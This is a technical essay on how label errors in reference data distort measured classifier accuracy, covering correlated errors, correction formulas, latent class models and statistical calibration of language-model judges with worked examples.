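All four classifiers produce the same table of agreements and disagreements with the reference, so we can't distinguish them from that table. A classifier's measured accuracy equals its true accuracy if it repeats exactly half of the label errors, and is too high if it repeats more or too low if it repeats fewer.

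*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple example to show that good labels are not always enough to determine a classifier's accuracy. Half of the items are positive, and the labels are right on 90% of each class. A classifier agrees with the labels on 90% of the items. It may be perfect, disagreeing only where the labels are wrong. Or it may repeat every wrong label and make mistakes on another 10% of the items, which gives it a true accuracy of 80%. Studying the raters more closely would not show which is the case, because the example already assumes that their error rate is known.

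Adding raters does not remove the problem. A majority vote cancels mistakes that only a few people make, but on an item that most people get wrong, a larger panel is more likely to choose the wrong label. Resnick and colleagues prove that no finite panel always gives classifiers the same scores as the true labels would. In some cases, scoring against a single rater ranks two classifiers correctly, while scoring against a panel of three reverses their order.

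Lam and Stork's exchange rate between noisy and clean labels assumes independent errors, but they also derived upper and lower bounds for errors that aren't independent. The bounds matter most for very good classifiers. Cormack and Kołcz consider labels that are wrong on 6% of emails. A spam filter with a true error rate of 0.5% could then have an apparent rate of 5.5% to 6.5%, and a filter with a true rate of 1% could have one of 5% to 7%. The worse filter could therefore appear better by up to 1.5 percentage points. Cormack and Kołcz's best real filter had an apparent error rate of 1.82% against careful labels, of which they estimated that 2.7% were wrong. The bounds allow a true rate of 0.9% to 4.5%, and they estimated 0.9% to 3.6%.

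### An antigen test whose misses overlap with the reference's

Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, derived the narrowest possible bounds on sensitivity and specificity when the reference's error rates are known, without assuming anything about how the two tests' errors are related. The possible pairs of sensitivity and specificity form a line, like the rows of the table above, where the lowest sensitivity goes with the lowest specificity. If the reference's error rates are only roughly known, the possible pairs form a collection of such lines.

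Obradović applied this to BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test whose maker had evaluated it against PCR. The test missed 15.4% of the people with a positive PCR result. Following other research, Obradović assumed that PCR finds 90% of infected people and never gives a false positive. Under these assumptions, PCR finds 90 of every 100 infected people, and the rapid test misses about 14 of those 90. The other 10 have a negative PCR result. The rapid test was positive for so few people with a negative PCR result that it can have found at most about 4 of these 10, so it misses between 20 and 24 of the 100 in total.

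Even the lower figure is above the apparent 15.4%. If the errors were independent, the rapid test would have found 8 or 9 of the 10 people whom PCR missed, so here the two-by-two table reveals shared errors, given the assumption about PCR. A true sensitivity of 76% to 80% may also fall short of the 80% that FDA initially required for emergency authorisation. The conclusion depends on PCR's assumed sensitivity of 90%. If PCR found every infected person, the apparent 15.4% would be right.

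Two tests may plausibly make the same errors when they use the same kind of sample, such as a nasal swab. Earlier medical researchers had argued that "highly correlated" errors inflate apparent sensitivity and specificity, but Obradović objects that they never defined the phrase. The paper replaces it with a "tendency to wrongly agree", meaning that when the reference is wrong, the test under study is more likely than not to make the same mistake. In the running example, this assumption narrows the range for the true error rate from 5.1%–10.7% to 7.9%–10.7%, so the true accuracy is at most the apparent accuracy.

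### Training on labels with the same faults

A classifier trained on labelled examples also learns the labellers' habits, and test labels usually come from the same process as training labels. The model that scores 98.8% on RVL-CDIP is an extreme case, since it must repeat most of the dataset's wrong labels. If the test pages are mislabelled as often as the rest, its true error rate is between 7.8% and 10.2% by the bounds.

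The best-known study of this effect is by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). They used software to flag labels that fitted badly with a trained model's predictions in ten popular test sets. Five paid online workers then looked at each flagged item, or at each item in a sample for the two largest sets. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the suspected errors. The estimated error rates were:

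| Type of data | Share of labels that are wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Images | MNIST 0.15%, CIFAR-10 0.54%, Caltech-256 1.54%, ImageNet 5.83%, CIFAR-100 5.85%, QuickDraw 10.12% |
| Text | 20news 1.09%, IMDB 2.90%, Amazon Reviews 3.90% |
| Audio | AudioSet 1.35% |

These are minimum figures, because the workers looked only at flagged items. When experts later examined a sample of ImageNet pictures that the software had not flagged, they found problems with 16% of the labels. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the true rate for ImageNet was closer to 20%. But in more than half of the additional cases, the given label was acceptable and a second label also fitted.

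They then compared 34 image classifiers on the ImageNet pictures for which the workers had agreed on a different label, about 3% of the test set. NASNet, a large model, ranked first on the original, wrong labels and 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, one of the smallest, went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning systematic mistakes in the labels, and that researchers may also have favoured designs that learned these mistakes, since those designs scored higher.

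The reversal was limited to the mislabelled subset, and correcting the labels left the ranking of the 34 models on the full test set essentially unchanged. Some reversal within the subset is to be expected, because an answer there can't match both the old label and the new one. The corrections may also favour certain models. For ImageNet, the software used the predictions of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, both to find suspicious labels and to propose replacements. ResNet-50 rose from 20th to 2nd within the subset when scored on the corrected labels.

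Northcutt and colleagues randomly removed correctly labelled pictures to see when a higher share of mislabelled ones would change the overall ranking. Once that share reached 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. A company that labels its data hastily could easily have a test set with that share of errors. With only the original labels, it would still see ResNet-50 ahead.

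### Reading the same image

A classifier and an expert can also make the same errors when the classifier's training has no link to the expert, because both work from the same incomplete evidence. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of a deep-learning algorithm for referable thoracic abnormalities on chest radiographs*, tested a commercial program on the chest X-rays of 5,887 people at three Korean health-screening centres. Everyone had also had a CT scan, which shows far more detail than an X-ray, within a month. Three radiologists used the CT scans to identify 618 people with an abnormality that needed follow-up. Three others then looked at those people's X-rays alone and noted whether they could see the abnormality.

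The program's area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random positive case outscores a random negative one, depended heavily on the reference:

| Who counts as positive | People | AUC | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abnormality found with the help of CT | 618 | 0.77 | 24% | 0.35 |
| Also visible to a radiologist on the X-ray | 405 | 0.84 | 18% | 0.30 |
| Also clearly visible on the X-ray | 227 | 0.87 | 11% | 0.20 |

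The program gave the same answers whichever reference was used. AUC rose because the stricter references dropped the abnormalities that are hard to see on an X-ray, which the program also tended to miss. F1 fell because the program still flagged about 1,820 people, but fewer of them counted as positive as the references became stricter. An evaluator could therefore use the same change of reference to argue that the program was better or worse, depending on the measure.

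This design probably understates the effect of an ordinary X-ray reference. The second group of radiologists read X-rays only from people whose CT was abnormal, so they could not add false positives. In a normal evaluation, they and the program might both have mistaken a harmless shadow for disease, and the program would have got credit for it. The program and radiologists can also make different errors on the same image. At one of the three centres, AUC rose only from 0.71 to 0.75. Many abnormalities there were of types the program was not built to find, so it could miss them even when radiologists saw them easily.

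The right reference depends on the question. The visible abnormalities are a fair standard if a clinic wants to know whether the program can do a radiologist's job with X-rays. To find out how many sick people screening will miss, the clinic needs the CT-based figures.

Most evaluations have no independent reference. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, examined 44 studies of programs that look for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. In 33 of them, the reference was a person's reading of the same image that the program received, and in one the source of the labels was unclear. Two had a mixed reference. Only eight used an independent reference, and two of those labelled X-rays by how treatment turned out years later, which is a different question. None of the 11 studies of three-dimensional scans used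 an independent reference.

Dental X-rays miss a lot of disease. In a study of human cadavers, a single digital X-ray revealed 27% of the inflammation that tissue samples confirmed, against 89% for a three-dimensional scan. Alkhattab and Bokhary ask what would follow if a program had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 against readers who find 27% of the disease, and if its answers depended on the disease only through what the readers saw. Its true sensitivity would be

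0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73 = 0.26

They present this as a scenario, and argue that a study of this kind cannot show even whether the apparent figure is too high or too low, since a program might notice lesions that the readers miss. That is true in general, but the prevalence of disease limits how high the true sensitivity can be. Suppose 100 of 1,000 teeth are diseased and readers never call a healthy tooth diseased. The readers mark 27 teeth, and the program finds 24 of them. It also flags 2% of the other 973 teeth, or about 19. Even if all of these were real lesions that the readers had missed, the program's true sensitivity would be only 0.44. If 20 teeth in 1,000 were diseased, the same rates would allow a true sensitivity of up to 0.97.

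Two studies have tested one family of commercial programs against the two kinds of reference. The programs' sensitivity was 92.3% against two people who read the same X-rays, and 47.9% against three-dimensional scans read by specialists who had not seen the program's answers. Dentists' sensitivity in the second study was 65.3%. The first study covered only 60 teeth, and the two studies differed in patients and design, so the change of reference may not explain the whole gap.

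Alkhattab and Bokhary separate this problem from incorporation bias, in which the program's own answer enters the reference. Hiding the program's answers from the readers prevents incorporation bias but does not help with a lesion that the image does not show. Readers can agree well and still miss such a lesion, and a later review of only the disagreements between program and reader would miss it too.

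### Labels made by a similar model

Developers increasingly use language models to write test labels, and the classifier under test may be a similar model or may have learned from the same one. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a small classifier for tasks such as routing customer messages. A single language model wrote each message to fit a chosen answer, then answered the message without seeing the intended answer. They kept only the messages on which the two answers matched. This removes occasional mistakes, but not those that the model makes both times.

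A model from a different family labeled the 1,065 test messages, and its labels differed from the original ones on 37 of them, or 3.5%. On those 37, the trained classifier matched the original labels about 22 times and the independent model's labels about 12 times. The classifier's accuracy was up to 1.5 percentage points lower when measured against the independent labels, depending on the test set. This gap is small, and it does not prove that the original labels were wrong, because the independent model makes mistakes too. Both language models may also share other errors that this comparison cannot detect.

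Cormack and Kołcz faced a similar problem when they built a new reference by combining the verdicts of all their spam filters. Measured against this reference, the best filter's error rate fell from 1.82% to 0.85%, and every other filter's fell as well. They argue that the combined labels are more accurate than the human ones. In their comparisons, the best single filter was closer to the truth than the careful labels, and the combination was at least as good as that filter. But they acknowledge that the combined labels may partly reflect "group think", because every filter used only the text of the message. An error rate of 0.85% is also at the very bottom of the range that the bounds allow for the best filter. To be that accurate, it would have to be right on nearly every message where it disagrees with the careful labels.

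When a language model grades other models, the error in measured accuracy differs from one model to the next. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used one model's answers as the reference for many others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever its own answer was the same. This inflation was largest for models from the judge's own provider. Each judge also understated the accuracy of better models because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong.

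A second judge is a weak check if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which choose a grade without writing any text. The two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than either agreed with human graders, and the language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The paper lists possible causes, including overly literal reading, similar training, a tendency to avoid top grades, and disagreement among the human graders themselves, but its data cannot distinguish between them.

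### Why some rankings survive

The formula for the true error rate also shows when shared errors change a ranking. For two classifiers tested on the same items, the label error rate η cancels:

e₁ − e₂ = (d₁ − d₂) + 2(b₁ − b₂)

If both classifiers repeat the same number of label errors, the measured gap in accuracy equals the true gap. If one repeats more, the measured gap shifts in its favour by two items for each extra error. In the running example, a classifier that repeats 14 of the 28 wrong labels scores 2.4 percentage points higher than an equally accurate one that repeats 2.

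Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, found the same pattern in simulations of medical tests. With an imperfect reference, the estimated differences in sensitivity and specificity between two tests were usually close to the truth. They were badly wrong only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's errors and the other test's errors were not. Odds ratios, another common way to compare tests, were distorted even when the errors were uncorrelated.

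For the same reason, a language-model judge is riskiest when it compares a model from its own provider with a competitor's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends checking each pair of model and judge against true labels. A single correction for the judge's overall error rate would not change the difference between b₁ and b₂.

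## Estimating true performance from label error rates

An evaluator who knows how often the reference labels are wrong can calculate the true table from the apparent one, as long as the classifier's errors and the label errors are independent. In the running example, the labels have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, and 108 of the 1,000 items are labelled positive. On average, 81.9 of these positive labels belong to the 135 items the classifier calls positive, and 26.1 to the other 865.

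### Working backwards from the apparent table

If none of the 1,000 items were truly positive, about 20 (2%) would still be labeled positive by mistake. Each truly positive item raises the expected number of positive labels by 0.88, because its chance of a positive label is 0.90 instead of 0.02. There are 108 positive labels, 88 more than 20, so an estimated 88/0.88 = 100 items are truly positive.

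The same reasoning works for any group of n items with k positive labels:

truly positive items = [k − (1 − label specificity) × n] / (label sensitivity + label specificity − 1)

Among the 135 items that the classifier calls positive, this gives (81.9 − 0.02 × 135)/0.88 = 90 true positives. Among the other 865, it gives (26.1 − 0.02 × 865)/0.88 = 10 false negatives. That leaves 45 false positives and 855 true negatives, and the evaluator can calculate any measure from these four counts.

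The formula applied to a whole test set is the Rogan-Gladen estimator from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which estimates how common a disease is when the test for it makes mistakes. Applying the formula separately to the items that a classifier accepts and rejects gives the correction for sensitivity and specificity that Staquet and colleagues published in 1981. Sherwin derived the correction again in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (2022) because the earlier papers gave too little detail to check, and showed that the results match.

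Only the correction for sensitivity and specificity requires the classifier's errors to be independent of the label errors. The label error rates apply to the test set as a whole, but they apply to the classifier's 135 positive calls only if the labels are as reliable there as elsewhere. If a classifier has the same apparent table but repeats 14 of the 28 label errors, the formula still gives a sensitivity of 0.90, although the true value is 0.78.

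### Small mistakes in the assumed rates

The correction is also sensitive to the assumed label error rates. The next table keeps the label sensitivity at 0.90 and changes only the specificity that the evaluator assumes:

| Assumed label specificity | Estimated false negatives | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 29.0 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 19.6 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
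| 0.98 (correct) | 10.0 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 0.97 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.96 | −9.9 | above 1 | 0.83 |

An error of one percentage point in the assumed label specificity changes the classifier's estimated sensitivity by eight to ten points. The classifier rejects 865 items, and 1% of those is nearly 9 items, about as many as the positives it actually missed. The assumed label sensitivity matters far less here. Changing it from 0.90 to 0.85 leaves the classifier's estimated sensitivity at exactly 0.90 and raises its estimated specificity only from 0.950 to 0.956.

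Estimates of how common something is have the same weakness. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test. Twelve of them, or 5.3%, tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test was positive for 208 of 221 people with HIV and negative for 31 of 32 people without it. Correcting for these error rates gives an estimated HIV prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from the 32 people without HIV. If two of them had tested positive instead of one, the corrected estimate would have been −1%.

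A negative count means that the observed labels don't fit the assumed rates. The rates may be wrong, or may come from a different population, as Edwards and colleagues point out. Chance in a small sample can also produce a negative count, and so can errors that are not independent. Evaluators can easily miss the problem if they round or truncate the result. One of Sherwin's worked examples, which uses invented data and a reference with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.90, reports a corrected specificity of 1.00 for the new test. The formula gives 1.015, which implies −0.8 false positives.

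Different assumed error rates can give very different estimates, even when none of them produces impossible counts. Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, studied specialists who read recordings of emergency patients' brain activity, first with full information and later without the patient's history or the technician's notes. The study used the first reading as the reference for the second and also corrected for inconsistency between readers. The second reading's estimated specificity was 0.64 if the first was perfect, and 0.81 if the first correctly identified 90% of abnormal recordings and 98% of normal ones. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because both readings used the same recording.

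### The BrainScan stroke study

Halil, Sitnikov and colleagues (2026) tried a range of assumed label error rates in *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*. They tested a commercial program that looks for ischaemic strokes, which are caused by a blocked artery, on 1,419 head CT scans at a Bulgarian hospital. The reference was the consensus of two radiologists, supplemented by later scans and the patient's clinical course where available.

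| | Reference: stroke | Reference: no stroke |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program flags the scan | 119 | 2 |
| Program does not flag it | 82 | 1,216 |

The program's apparent sensitivity is 59.2% and its apparent specificity is 99.8%. The researchers kept only the two radiologists' consensus, not their separate readings, so they could not measure how often the radiologists disagreed. Instead, they corrected the table using nine assumed combinations of reference sensitivity (0.95, 0.97 or 0.99) and specificity (0.97, 0.99 or 0.999). Six combinations gave negative counts. The other three, all with a reference sensitivity of 0.99, gave the program a corrected sensitivity between 59.6% and 72.8%.

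Halil and colleagues also drew the reference's sensitivity and specificity at random 50,000 times, from distributions centred on 0.92 and 0.98, and discarded every draw that led to a negative count. Only 15 draws remained. Their median corrected sensitivity was 65.6%, a result Halil and colleagues call exploratory.

The first row of the table shows why there are so many failures. The program flagged 121 scans, and the reference rejected only 2 of them, or 1.7%. If the reference missed strokes independently of the program, it would miss the same share of the strokes the program finds as of all strokes. Halil and colleagues conclude that the reference must find more than about 98.3% of strokes, and that their corrected estimates are therefore stable.

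That conclusion is too strong, partly because the formula ignores chance variation in the observed counts. If all 121 flagged scans really showed strokes, a reference that finds 97% of strokes would reject two or fewer of them about 29% of the time, and one that finds 95% would do so about 6% of the time. The inversion rules out both references. For a reference that finds 92%, the average in the random draws, the probability is only 0.3%, so chance is a poor explanation in that case.

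The more serious problem is the assumption that the program and the reference make independent errors. Early strokes are often faint on CT, and both the program and the radiologists read the same scans. The reference could miss 8% of strokes and still confirm nearly every flag, if the program also missed most of those strokes. With no false positives in the reference, there would then be about 218 strokes instead of 201, and the program's true sensitivity would be about 55%, below the uncorrected 59%, whereas the correction for independent errors raises the estimate. Later scans and discharge examinations probably caught some of the faint strokes, but the study doesn't report how many diagnoses depended on them.

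The 49,985 discarded draws show that the assumed rates and the independence assumption cannot both be right. Discarding the draws keeps the independence assumption but abandons the rates, even though the researchers chose those rates as typical of radiologists' consensus.

### Estimating the error rates from the answers themselves

Often nobody has measured the label error rates, but latent class models can estimate them from how several sets of answers agree and disagree. The latent, or hidden, class is the true label.

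Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how this can work with just two tests, and counting equations explains why. Two tests on one group of people produce four counts. Their total is fixed, so they supply three independent numbers. There are five unknowns: the prevalence, and a sensitivity and a specificity for each test. Hui and Walter added a second group of people with a different prevalence. That adds three more numbers but only one more unknown:

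| Design | Independent numbers | Unknowns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two tests, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Two tests, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four tests, one population | 15 | 9 |

Each number gives an equation. For example, with prevalence p:

share positive on both tests = p × sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂ + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity₁) × (1 − specificity₂)

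Multiplying the two sensitivities is correct only if the tests' errors are independent. The two populations must also differ in prevalence, because otherwise the second repeats the equations of the first. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* also lists the assumption that each test works equally well in both populations. This is hard to guarantee, since a population with more disease may also have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect.

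Even with as many equations as unknowns, there are usually two solutions that are mirror images of each other, as *Use of latent class models to accommodate inter-laboratory variation* points out. In the running example, the equations also hold if 90% of the items are positive and the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.05 and a specificity of 0.10. An evaluator can usually reject the mirror image because it would mean that every rater does worse than guessing.

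Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 for many raters and any number of categories. It alternates between guessing the true labels and estimating how good the raters are:

1. Guess each item's true label, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate the prevalence of each category and each rater's error rates.
3. For each item and each possible true label, multiply the label's prevalence by the probability that each rater would give the answer they gave. Rescale the products so that they add up to 1.
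4. Use these probabilities as the new guesses, and repeat from step 2 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose 10% of items are positive. The classifier from the running example calls an item positive, the reference label is negative, and a careless third rater with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.80 calls it positive. The product for "positive" is 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.0063, and for "negative" it is 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.98 × 0.20 = 0.0088. The probability that the item is positive is therefore 0.0063 / (0.0063 + 0.0088) = 42%. A majority vote would have labeled it positive, because it gives the careless rater's opinion the same weight as the others'.

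Jung and Lease (2012), in *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels*, used a version of this method to score ten programs that had judged 16,758 search results as relevant or not, then compared the estimated scores with scores from 1,000 expert labels. The estimates correlated well with the expert-based scores on three of four measures. A simpler method, which usually did as well, picks one program's answer at random as the reference for each item, scores all the programs, and averages the scores over 1,000 repetitions. Both methods beat the majority vote. A high correlation means that programs with better expert-based scores tended to get better estimates, but the estimates could still all be too high.

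### When the raters share errors

Step 3 multiplies the raters' probabilities, so the Dawid-Skene method also assumes independent errors. As an extreme case, suppose the three raters are the reference labels of the running example, an exact copy of them, and a perfect classifier. The labels and the copy never disagree, which under independence is possible only if neither ever makes a mistake (ignoring the mirror-image solution, in which both are always wrong). The model therefore estimates that the labels and the copy are perfect, and that the perfect classifier has a sensitivity of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.99.

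Less extreme dependence tends to have the same effect. According to *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, the model overestimates both sensitivity and specificity when errors are positively correlated across all the tests. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common causes of dependence. The tests may measure the same substance, or they may all work less well on mild cases.

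*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* showed in simulations that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates and made their intervals too likely to miss the true values. This was still much better than treating one of the imperfect tests as a gold standard. In the copy example it is no better, because the model ends up treating the faulty labels as error-free.

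Some models, such as those compared in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, include terms for the dependence between tests. Each dependent pair can add two unknowns, one for positive items and one for negative items, so these models need more tests or more populations. With two tests in two populations, or three tests in one, a model that assumes independence has as many unknowns as equations, so the data can't show whether the assumption holds. Four tests in one population leave six spare equations, which allow some checking. Even then, the analyst has to decide which tests might be dependent, ideally from knowledge of how they work.

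### Correcting a language-model judge

Developers who use a language model as a judge often have humans label a small sample of the answers it grades. They can then measure the judge's errors instead of assuming them. They usually want to estimate a share, such as how often the graded model fails or how many of its answers are correct, so the graded model's accuracy is a kind of prevalence.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the Rogan-Gladen approach with prediction-powered inference (PPI) in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. Suppose a judge with the error rates of the running classifier marks 13.5% of 10,000 answers as failures. Humans label another 200 randomly chosen answers and find 20 failures, while the judge marks 27 of the same 200 as failures. The Rogan-Gladen approach uses the 200 to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and gives (0.135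 − 0.05)/0.85 = 10%. PPI subtracts the average gap between judge and humans, 3.5 percentage points, from the judge's 13.5%. This also gives 10%, but with less random error. A tuned version, PPI++, weights the judge's answers according to how closely they track the human labels.

Chen and colleagues' variance formulas give these standard errors, in percentage points, when the true failure rate is 10%:

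| Method | Good judge (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.95) | Weak judge (both 0.60) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 human labels only | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.9 | 17.5 |
| PPI | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| PPI++ | 1.4 | 2.1 |

With the good judge, 200 human labels give an estimate about as precise as 440 human labels would alone. The weak judge adds almost no precision, and the Rogan-Gladen correction makes the estimate worse than using the human labels alone because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.60 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.2. PPI++ avoids this by giving the weak judge almost no weight.

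They also tested the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots, using votes on 10% of the comparisons and a judge for the rest. For some pairs, the judges' uncorrected intervals missed the true win rate in every trial. Rogan-Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1. PPI++ intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide and contained the true win rate about as often as intended. But a 90% interval based on 41 to 49 human votes alone is about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so these judges seem to have added little.

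Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, studied when using a model as a judge reduces the number of human labels needed. Eight models judged one another's answers to difficult multiple-choice questions. Calibrating the judge took fewer human labels than having humans check a random sample of answers in only 6 of the 56 pairs. On a second set of questions, which had images, it took fewer labels in none of the pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 answers about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would be about 81% accurate. The comparison uses the Rogan-Gladen correction, and judges would probably compare better with PPI++.

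*The RAT* (2026) concludes that many labels from a judge with a high false-positive rate cannot replace even a modest number of human labels. The paper, which evaluates systems that look up documents before answering, added up to 5,000 judge labels to 200 human-annotated examples.

Other methods model the judge's error rates but limit the effect of errors in estimating them. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate while restricting the judge's error rates to a plausible range calculated from the human-labelled examples. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also split the answers by the judge's confidence. If the range is wrong, the estimate is biased, and more data do not remove the bias. They also show that when failures are rare, a mistake in the judge's false-positive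 rate biases the estimate more than an equal mistake in sensitivity, nine times as much at a failure rate of 10%.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. With a limit of 10% and the good judge above, the judge would mark 13.5% of the answers from a model exactly at the limit as failures. The test sets a stricter threshold to allow for chance and for uncertainty about the judge. With 200 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a 5% risk of passing a model that should fail, the threshold is 10.8% of answers marked as failures, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 6.8%. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, the threshold would correspond to a true failure rate of 9.3%. Feng and colleagues call the loss from not knowing them the "oracle gap".

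Unlike latent class models, PPI and its relatives do not need independent errors. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a method that chooses at random which answers humans check. The method's guarantee held even when the correlation between the judges' errors rose from about 0.16 to 0.82, and when all the judges failed together on about 8% of the items. The guarantee comes from the random checks, so bad judges only make the method less efficient. However, the human-checked answers must come from the same population as the rest, and Chen and colleagues leave answers that change after calibration to future work.

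### When the human labels are wrong too

All of these guarantees concern the share of answers that humans would mark as failures, which can differ from the true share if the humans make mistakes. If they make errors at the same rates as the reference labels in the running example, they mark 10.8% of the answers as failures when the true share is 10%. PPI then converges on 10.8%, and more human labels only make the wrong figure look more precise. The Rogan-Gladen correction also converges on 10.8%. It uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity as measured against the human labels, which are 0.76 and 0.94, and with those rates the formula gives the humans' figure.

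In an appendix, Choi and colleagues extend their method to human labels that contain errors. If the human error rates are known, the evaluator applies the Rogan-Gladen formula again to the human result, which gives (0.108 − 0.02)/0.88 = 0.10. This second correction increases the variance of the estimate by a factor of 1/0.88², or about 1.3 here, and by more if the human error rates are themselves estimates.

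To recover the judge's true error rates as well, they solve two equations. The human labels split the judge's positive calls into those that the humans confirm (8.19% of all answers) and those that they reject (5.31%):

0.0819 = 0.90 × x + 0.02 × y
0.0531 = 0.10 × x + 0.98 × y

Here x is the share of all answers that are failures and that the judge marks as failures, and y is the share that the judge wrongly marks as failures. The solution is x = 0.09 and y = 0.045, so the judge's sensitivity is 0.09/0.10 = 0.90 and its false-positive rate is 0.045/0.90 = 0.05. This calculation again inverts the apparent table, and it is valid only if the judge's errors are independent of the humans'. The corrected failure rate doesn't require that independence, so an evaluator who suspects that the judge and the humans tend to make the same errors can still trust the failure rate, but not the judge's sensitivity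 and specificity.

Choi and colleagues simulated human checks with the exact answers to multiple-choice questions, so they did not test this extension on real human errors. Such questions have perfect or nearly perfect reference answers. Open-ended answers are harder, partly because human error rates depend on what people are checking.

*From Alarms to Probabilities* describes this problem in industrial monitoring, where reviewers check alarms about possible machine faults. In a blind test on the hardest cases, reviewers wrongly confirmed 58% of the normal recordings. The study assumes a false-positive rate of 5% to 10% for groups of alarms with clear sounds and 15% to 30% for a group with many hard cases, and corrects each group separately. The corrected estimate depends heavily on the assumed rate. If reviewers confirm 30% of the alarms in a group and never miss a real fault, the true share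 of faults is 18% at a false-positive rate of 15%, and zero at 30%.

According to Choi and colleagues, if nobody knows how reliable the human labels are, one label per answer generally isn't enough to determine the true accuracy. The evaluator needs further assumptions, repeated labels, or a set of answers that experts have adjudicated.

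## Relabelling and adjudicating the test data

An evaluator can correct the labels instead of adjusting the score for their errors. The simplest way is to collect several labels for each item and take the majority. If three annotators label the running example, each with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, and their errors are independent, the majority label is wrong for only 2.8% of the positive items, because at least two annotators have to miss the same one, and for about 0.1% of the negative items. About 4 of the 1,000 labels are then wrong instead of 28, and the expected F1 of a perfect classifier rises from 0.87 to 0.98.

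### When a majority vote is not enough

A vote helps much less if the annotators are careless or tend to make the same mistake. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, paid three online crowd workers per item to judge whether one text was factually consistent with another. Fleiss' kappa among the workers was 0.07, even though the researchers had rejected about half the answers for faults such as copied explanations. The majority called 76% of the items consistent, far more than really were. Labelling an item inconsistent if any worker said so came closer to the corrected labels, with a weighted F1 of 0.64 against 0.53 for the majority vote, presumably because the workers mostly erred by overlooking inconsistencies.

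Annotators can also agree with each other and still be of little use. In SummEval, five crowd workers and three experts rated 1,600 machine-written summaries from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.50 among the crowd workers and 0.58 among the experts, but Nahum and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.04 between the crowd's median ratings and the experts'. Ratings from more of the same workers would have given a more precise estimate of the crowd's opinion without bringing it closer to the experts'.

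The best way to combine answers depends on the kind of mistake people make. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had two separate panels of three radiologists read each of 1,100 chest X-rays. They then measured how well the two panels' labels matched, using Krippendorff's alpha:

| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Positive if any reader says so | After discussion |
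| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Opaque area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

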